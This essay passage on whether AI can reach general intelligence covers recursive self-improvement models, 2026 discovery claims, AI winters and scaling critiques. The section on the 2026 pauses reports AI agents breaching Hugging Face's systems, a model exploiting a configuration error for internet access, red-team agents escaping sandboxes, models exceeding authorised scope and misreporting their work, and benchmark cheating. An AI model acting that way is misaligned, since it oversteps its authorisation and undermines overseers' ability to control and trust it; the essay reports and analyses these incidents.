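Suppose a learner watching the lights considers only two explanations, that the left light controls the right and that the right controls the left, and gives each a probability of 50%. Both predict every observation equally well, so after a million observations each still has a probability of 50%. The learner can tell them apart by pressing the switch. But if the box contains a hidden timer, that explanation isn't on the learner's list, and adjusting the probabilities of the other two will never add it, so somebody has to think of it first.

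Thomas says that a language model's design, set of tokens and context length give it a fixed list of this kind. Training moves the model within the list but cannot extend it. He defines AGI as a system that can create and improve explanations without limit, so an AGI would have to be able to revise the list itself.

The weak point is the claim that a fixed design limits a system to a fixed list of ideas. The design of a human brain changes little in a lifetime, yet people think of new explanations. A language model can write the sentence "perhaps a hidden timer controls both lights", or a program that simulates the timer, without any change to its design. Solomonoff's learner does have a fixed list, but the list contains every computable explanation, so what matters in practice is whether a system can find the useful ones.

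Current training methods also include something like criticism, such as when Lean rejects an invalid step from AlphaProof. Thomas could fairly answer that people decided what counts as an error.

He has a separate explanation for why language models often seem creative, which he calls "borrowed intelligence". The person in the conversation chooses the questions, notices mistakes, supplies missing facts and keeps the good answers. On this view, the new knowledge comes from the person, so a model working alone should produce much less of it.

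### Discoveries claimed in 2026

OpenAI provided a test of that prediction on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American, nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

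Checking of the proofs is incomplete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in one proof, and revised fourteen others. A Lean proof rules out such errors but does not show that the result is new. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians may need months or years to confirm results of that importance.

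People gave the model about 4,000 problems and decided which results were significant enough to publish. They also edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it easier to read. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, although an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to do so. It is therefore unknown how much help the prompts contained.

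If most of the proofs hold up, they are strong evidence against the idea of borrowed intelligence, because nobody corrected the model partway through a proof. Publishing only the successes makes the model look more reliable than it is, but the failed attempts don't invalidate the correct proofs.

The manuscripts are weaker evidence about the abstraction barrier. People had already stated at least the best-known problems in terms of existing concepts, so solving them gives new results within those concepts. A proof can still introduce a new concept. Around 1830, Évariste Galois introduced the concept of a group while solving an old problem about which equations have solutions of a certain form. The manuscripts may contain such a concept, but mathematicians would recognise it by its usefulness elsewhere, which takes time. Even then, the model would have formed the concept from human mathematics,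 not from raw data.

The other claim concerns biology. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a Copenhagen research group had studied the system for four years and, by its own account, had shared its findings with Claude. That makes Claude's contribution hard to separate from the group's. Only laboratory tests can confirm what an enzyme does, and public accounts do not make clear how much of that evidence existed before Claude became involved. The discovery as announced is a new result within an existing concept, because biologists have studied enzymes since the nineteenth century. If Claude worked from the Copenhagen findings, it also began with data that people had collected and interpreted.

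## Whether AI systems can drive their own improvement

An AI system's discovery about AI might help to make the next discovery. It could therefore have a larger effect than a new theorem, which does not improve the system that proved it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the research that produces their successors, and the successors then improve it further.

The noughts-and-crosses program could improve only within a fixed design. Experience changed the numbers in its table but could never have led the program to change its learning rule or replace the table with a neural network. A system that improves its design would change those things too.

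Genewein and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover three kinds of improvement. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors. They can produce data for their successors to learn from, as AlphaZero did while its design stayed the same. Groups of AI systems can also specialise and use the resources this saves to support more specialists. But if a system's design is what limits it, only a better design will help.

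### Proving that a change is an improvement

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The machine in his *Gödel Machines* starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a set of axioms and a proof searcher. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and its utility, which is the quantity it has to maximise. The searcher runs programs that print proofs, and the machine rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that

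$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility if it makes this change now}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{utility if it keeps searching}]$$

An AI system could be designed to rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. If it finds a change that would make it 10% faster, it must also prove that making this change now is better than waiting for one that might make it 50% faster. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) concludes that every rewrite is therefore globally optimal, because the machine has already proved that looking for alternatives isn't worthwhile. This guarantee depends on the axioms the machine uses in its proofs being correct.

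The need for proof rules out most useful changes. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to prove that a particular useful change is an improvement. A more practical difficulty is that a design's value usually depends on facts about the world. To prove that a new network will recognise photographs better, the machine would need axioms about what photographs look like. Engineers instead tried convolution and found that it worked. A Gödel machine without axioms about the world might keep its first program forever.

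The 2007 paper also argues that if no rewrite is provably useful, "humans will not find one either". That is true only if finding a useful rewrite includes proving that it is useful. People often adopt changes because they worked in tests, and accept that some will turn out to be mistakes.

### Trying changes and keeping the best

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaced proof with testing. It is a coding agent that edits its own code, tries each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent and the procedure for choosing which version to edit next did not change.

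AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, applies a similar method to other programs:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which scores any program.
2. A language model proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best ones that work correctly join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

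According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also accounts for differences such as length and complexity to keep the pool varied.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The overall saving was smaller because the operation was a small part of the training. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a real but weak feedback loop.

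AlphaEvolve automates the search for a better program but not the decision about what counts as better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

The learning rule that Silver and others discovered by machine in 2025 is a more fundamental change, because a learning rule determines how a system uses all its experience. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) put the rule itself into a neural network with parameters $\eta$, and trained it in two nested loops:

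$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + U_\eta(\text{the agent's experience})$$

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha \times \text{slope of the agents' later reward with respect to } \eta$$

In the inner loop, each agent plays its own game and updates its parameters, $\theta$, using the current rule, $U_\eta$. The outer loop then changes the rule in the direction that should increase the agents' reward. The rule starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful.

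The agents also make predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify. By the end of training, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards. The rule worked for agents with many more parameters than the agents used to discover it. Oh and colleagues got better rules by adding more varied environments. But people designed the outer loop, and the discovered rule plays no part in running it. For the process to be recursive, a better learning rule would have to make the system better at discovering learning rules.

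### When improvement speeds itself up

A simple model shows what would happen if AI systems did all the research into improving themselves, using a fixed stock of chips. Their efficiency doubles when they need half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability, so each doubling also doubles the work they do each month. Let $r$ be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

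Each doubling of efficiency then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| $r$ | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
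| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

When $r$ is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No physical system can double infinitely many times, so at least one assumption must fail before then. When $r$ is 0.5, progress keeps slowing down even though machines do all the research. In this model, an intelligence explosion happens only if $r$ is above 1, whereas the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about.

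The model also assumes that $r$ never changes and that improvements take effect immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement and the resulting increase in research productivity. For example, a better training method helps with research only after somebody has trained a model with it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts $r$ at about 1. This figure is very uncertain. They also cite estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year in the largest pre-training runs, or tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If effort triples each year, those rates would make $r$ about 0.8 or 2.1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of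 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$, with 1.2 in the middle.

People still do much of the research, so effort may grow more slowly than efficiency. If each doubling of efficiency multiplies effort by $2^f$, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-f}$ times as long as the one before, and progress speeds up only if $r \times f$ is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues use an equivalent condition based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would speed up by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about 15% more productive with the newer model.

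Cunningham and colleagues take their figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of a model released in February 2025, so the gain comes to 9% a point. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, but if it is right, $f$ is about 0.56. With $r$ at 1 and no growth in staff or chips, successive doublings would then take 12, 16 and 22 months.

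However, 9% is an average, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the gain over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. So the calculation is decent evidence that progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over the whole period, but weak evidence about the next model.

Even above the threshold, the acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for only one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and improving that process further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI systems could become very good at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, including many in AI research, well before they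 improve as much at other work in the economy.

### What happened in 2026

Several companies now report that AI does a large part of their research. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet the company found no sustained twofold acceleration.

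These two findings are compatible. If all research tasks took equally long and were done one after another, and Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Other measures also show smaller gains the closer they are to research progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while its staff reported only a fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, most of them outside Anthropic, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

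Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that an acceleration has begun. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Most tests of AI systems as researchers use tasks that a program can score, such as making a small model train faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of writing papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper.

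The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but the researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing tests. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of changing the design. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

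Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approaches. But their criticisms largely matched those of the automated reviewers, and a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. More capable models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, the agents may already have the skills that matter most, and their poor judgement would be less of an obstacle.

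### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

$r$ can still be above 1. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so $r$ was roughly 5 for chips. But $f$ was small, meaning that better chips did not lead to proportionally more chip research, so progress didn't explode.

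Genewein and colleagues answer that a company could start running 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by diverting computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines more spending, better chips and better algorithms, grows tenfold each year. At that rate, after about 15 months, 18 times as many artificial researchers would use the same share of effective computing power as the original number did at the start.

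This reply is partly circular, because it relies on algorithms continuing to get three times more efficient each year. If algorithms stopped improving and spending stayed flat, better chips would take about seven years to provide an 18-fold increase. The copies might also all have the same ideas.

A recent change at OpenAI could help settle whether AI systems can drive their own improvement. The company said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If its algorithms improve no faster over the next year or two, harder problems or another bottleneck are probably limiting the benefit of the agents' extra work. Outsiders can't currently check how fast the algorithms are improving, because companies have published little about the computing power they have used to train models since 2024.

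### Computing power for experiments

A million artificial researchers would still have to share the chips they use to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If good research needs both ideas and experiments, adding ideas without adding experiments will soon stop helping.

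Small experiments may not be a good substitute for large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many improvements in algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability, $C$, depends on the quality of the algorithms, $A$, and the computing power used for training, $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

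If $A$ is 10 and $T$ is 5, $C$ is 25. Raising $A$ to 1,000 leaves $C$ at 25, because there isn't enough computing power to make use of the better algorithms. But researchers may have found mostly improvements that help at large scale because they cared about large training runs. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for other kinds.

Genewein and colleagues think better AI researchers could need fewer experiments because they would start with better hypotheses. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested instead ran many experiments and drew poor conclusions from them. A larger budget would not have helped.

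A company could test whether experiments limit how much AI labour speeds up research by randomly giving its research teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power. If a team with ten times the AI labour but the same computing power made nearly as much progress as a team with ten times as much of both, experiments would not be a serious bottleneck. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to answer the question from past data, but their results were inconclusive. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much they would gain from twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

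### Chips and energy

Developers have escaped some of these limits by buying more chips, but they can't keep increasing their spending at the present rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year for a decade. At that rate, annual spending of $500 billion would reach about $120 trillion in six years, roughly the output of the world economy. Data centres also need electricity and land. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

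Genewein and colleagues reply that more capable AI would earn more money, which could pay for more chips and power stations, and that AI research would reduce how much of both a given task needs. They expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold each year, even if spending stops growing.

The first reply depends on income catching up with spending. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still provide most of the money for research and computing power. An electricity shortage that held back the supply of chips for a year or two would be a good test of the second reply. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, AI research would not depend heavily on ever more hardware. If they also slowed, much of the past progress in algorithms probably came from having more chips to experiment with.

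### Processes that cannot be hurried

The faster operation that AlphaEvolve found for training Gemini was software, so DeepMind could use it almost immediately. A better circuit has to be manufactured first. A new chip typically takes two years or more to go from design to mass production, and a new factory takes several years to build. Faster thinking shortens only the design stage, just as it can't shorten the year-long test of a new treatment.

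Genewein and colleagues largely accept this point and expect physical work to slow self-improvement. But they argue that digital experiments are delayed less and that simulations can replace some physical tests. They add that simulations of complex systems, such as the weather or a new organism, soon become inaccurate.

Physical delays therefore limit hardware improvements much more than software improvements. How much they matter overall depends on how far software can improve without new chips. Engineers could measure this by recording each year how much less time one type of chip needs to train a model to a fixed standard. If the gains continued for many years, slow factories would not prevent rapid self-improvement, but if they faded after two or three, progress would have to wait for the next generation of chips.

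## Whether progress towards general intelligence is one-way

People who think progress is one-way believe that AI moves along a single scale to general intelligence, by the same methods and without lasting setbacks. They allow for short delays, such as a stall of a year or two if gains in software faded until better chips arrived.

Some of these four claims can be true without the others. Chess programs have improved almost continuously on a single rating scale since the 1960s, but their programmers changed methods more than once, and the progress led to very good chess, not to general intelligence.

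### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought that optimists were committing a "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, by assuming that AI lay at the end of a continuum, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counted as progress towards it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

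A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree is closer to the moon, by about one part in 13 million. If monkeys kept finding taller trees, a graph of their record heights would rise steadily until they reached the tallest trees, at about 115 metres. So the optimist makes two mistakes: choosing a poor measure of progress towards the goal and assuming that the method will keep working.

But little early progress doesn't prove that a method is a dead end. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, and rockets took people to the moon 43 years later. Engineers could tell that rockets weren't a dead end because physics explained what a larger rocket would do. AI researchers have no comparable theory of general intelligence. The first-step fallacy is therefore a good reason not to treat early success as proof that a method will lead to general intelligence,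 but it doesn't establish that today's systems are a dead end.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes three other fallacies that encourage overconfidence.

The tasks that are hard for machines are often not the ones that are hard for people, though people expect them to be. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, but Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine.

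Researchers also name programs and tests after the abilities they hope for. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott advised anyone who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. Mitchell applies the same criticism to benchmarks, noting that when a program beats people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, newspapers report that computers read better than people.

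The last fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. She thinks human intelligence depends closely on the body and the emotions, and that nobody has shown it can be separated from them.

The first of these three has held up well. Mitchell counted complex mathematical problems among the things that machines find relatively easy, so the proofs of 2026 are roughly what she would have predicted. Her argument about the body looks weaker, because models without bodies now hold long conversations, and in 2021 she listed conversation among the technologies that had proved harder than expected. She could still point to robots, which learn to handle ordinary objects much more slowly than infants do.

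### Whether abilities lie on one scale

Suppose a model scores 95 on tasks with checkable answers and 20 on tasks that need judgement, while a person scores 60 and 70. Which of them is ahead overall depends on how the two kinds of task are weighted. With equal weights, the person leads by 65 to 57.5, but if checkable tasks count double, the model leads by 70 to 63.3.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids setting weights by hand. Epoch AI assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

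$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. If $\alpha_b$ is 0.1 and a model is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 73%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

The formula is built on a single scale, since it gives each model one number, so it can't be used to prove that such a scale exists. It fits fairly well because models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others. That is good evidence that a single number captures much of the difference between language models. It doesn't show that people belong on the same scale, since their strengths have a different pattern.

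In November 2026, METR looked for such differences by adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had helped test AI agents on unpublished research questions, said the results did not surprise him.

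This is evidence against placing people and models on a single scale, although it covers only two kinds of task. The tests also measured models at only one point in time. Models might be improving at judgement just as quickly from a lower starting point, and METR would have to repeat the tests with later models to find out.

Reliability is uneven too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, was right on all five attempts for 62.5% of a set of questions about spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, it would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt. The resulting error rate, about one in eleven, would be too high for an accountant, however fast the work was done.

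### AI winters

Mitchell describes two "AI winters", periods when funding for AI collapsed. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network by Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few problems perceptrons could solve. For example, a single artificial neuron can't represent the rule "red or spotted, but not both". In 1973 official reports in Britain and the United States were very negative about AI's prospects, and both countries cut funding sharply.

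Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. Japan started its large Fifth Generation project, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative. But expert systems often failed in new situations, because the specialists relied on common sense they had never written down. A second AI winter began in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised not to use the words "artificial intelligence" in job applications.

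Funding fell and reputations suffered during these AI winters, but programs kept the abilities they already had. Chess programs kept improving through the second winter, and one beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers also published an early convolutional network in 1989, as that winter began.

Neural networks fared worse than the field as a whole. They lost favour after 1969, returned in the 1980s, and lost favour again because they didn't scale to complex problems. They became dominant only after about 2010, when researchers had large datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The perceptron's limits applied to a single layer of neurons, and adding a second layer removes the limit in the example. So a method can be neglected for decades and still prove important.

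This refutes the claim that progress never stalls, at least for particular methods. It is weaker evidence that the best available abilities could decline, because companies would still have their models after a crash. But investors still pay for much of today's research and computing power, and if they suddenly lost confidence, progress could slow greatly. There was little sign of this in November 2026, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

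### The pauses of 2026

The interruptions of 2026 had a different cause. OpenAI stopped work because of what its models could do, not because they had disappointed anyone.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research environments more secure. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that some smaller training had resumed but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

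In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

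OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

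When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model already existed and kept its abilities. The training pauses did halt capability gains, but the two general ones lasted only 25 days in total, at one company. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent rate on Epoch's index, 25 days of progress is about one point. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with less text generated, so the interruptions had no obvious effect on capability.

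Good behaviour may not carry over from one version to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had gone beyond it 48% of the time. Within weeks, OpenAI was withholding the next version, partly because that model had failed to stay within scope. The tests may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the newer model was worse.

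OpenAI also said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If that is right, and if companies keep to their safety standards, pauses could become longer or more frequent as models improve, slowing progress for a reason that played no part in either AI winter.

### Whether the same methods will go on working

Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe two rival schools of early AI. One used logic and regarded minds and digital computers as systems that manipulate symbols. The other used statistics and tried to imitate the brain. Hubert Dreyfus aimed his criticism mainly at the first school. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he described his book as a view of "a bygone period of history". Today's language models descend from the second school.

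The methods have already changed, so no single approach produced all the progress so far. Even since 2020, developers have had to add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to pre-training. The claim that neural networks and current kinds of training will be enough from now on is still worth testing.

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. He gives four main reasons:

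- A network's inputs and outputs are fixed, and changing them means training again from scratch.
- Gradient descent needs an objective with a slope, and many tasks have none.
- Gradient-based learning has no place for hard rules or complex structured data.
- Repeated rounds of self-training bring smaller and smaller gains, which eventually stop.

Sublime concludes from a network's fixed inputs and outputs that it is "absolutely impossible" for the network to connect to systems it was never meant to reach. But OpenAI's agents connected to such systems in 2026 by writing commands for other software to carry out. Engineers can also extend a trained network without starting again, as Meta's researchers did when they added a predictor for robot actions to V-JEPA 2.

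The objection about slopes overlooks how reinforcement learning works. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $r$ is the reward for it, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{answer})\,\big]$$

The left side is the slope of the average reward with respect to the parameters $\theta$. On the right, the reward is a number that multiplies a slope, so only the model's probabilities need to have a slope. Training therefore still works when Lean gives a reward of 1 or 0.

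Sublime's argument about hard rules is stronger. A network trained by gradient descent may learn to follow a rule almost always, but nothing guarantees that it always will. AlphaProof got its guarantee from Lean, which isn't a neural network. This suggests that the best systems may be hybrids, but it is an obstacle to AGI only if the whole system has to be a neural network.

His argument about self-training uses a quantity $L$, which measures how far a trained network can go beyond its examples. It is zero if the network can handle only problems like those in its training data and positive if it can handle more. Sublime assumes that for a fixed design and a fixed field of problems,

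$$\lim_{S\to\infty} L = 0$$

where $S$ is the number of training examples, relative to the size of the model. He infers that improvement must stop.

But $L$ can also reach zero because the network has succeeded. Suppose a network trains on a tenth of the problems in a field and learns to solve three tenths of the field's problems. It trains on those and solves seven tenths, then trains again and solves them all, so $L$ falls to zero because nothing is left to learn. Sublime thinks general AI would face an endless supply of problems, but even then, gains that shrink towards zero can add up without limit, as in the series $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \cdots$. The plateaus observed in R-Zero and similar systems are better evidence for his conclusion than the formula is.

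Many researchers share his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, as saying that investment in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results had always seemed to him "misplaced".

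The survey is old for this field. AIhub dates the work on the report to between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Academics also rarely see what companies are about to release. But higher scores alone don't prove the respondents wrong, because they rejected the idea that the method was sufficient and didn't predict that scores would stop rising. Ilya Sutskever, who had inside knowledge that most academics lack, reached a similar conclusion when he said the field had returned to an age of research.

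### Walls that fell

Optimists can answer that critics have predicted many limits that models later passed. A recent example is FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

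The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The change of version can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible to get right, the first score would be only about 9% on the remaining problems.

Broader measures have risen too. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Among released models, the faster pace has been roughly steady since 2024.

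METR found signs of a further acceleration inside Anthropic, where it had access to internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on a benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the figure for well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3. In September Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace, but METR also included newer, unreleased models. The main weakness is that the published report lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. METR adds that the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

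METR's time horizons have risen from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Soon afterwards, METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests had too few long tasks, and cheating made its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. The November 2026 tests include longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long some of them would take a person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

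A horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model can reliably do a week's work. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, and about 95% of the time on 2-hour tasks.

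### From tests to work

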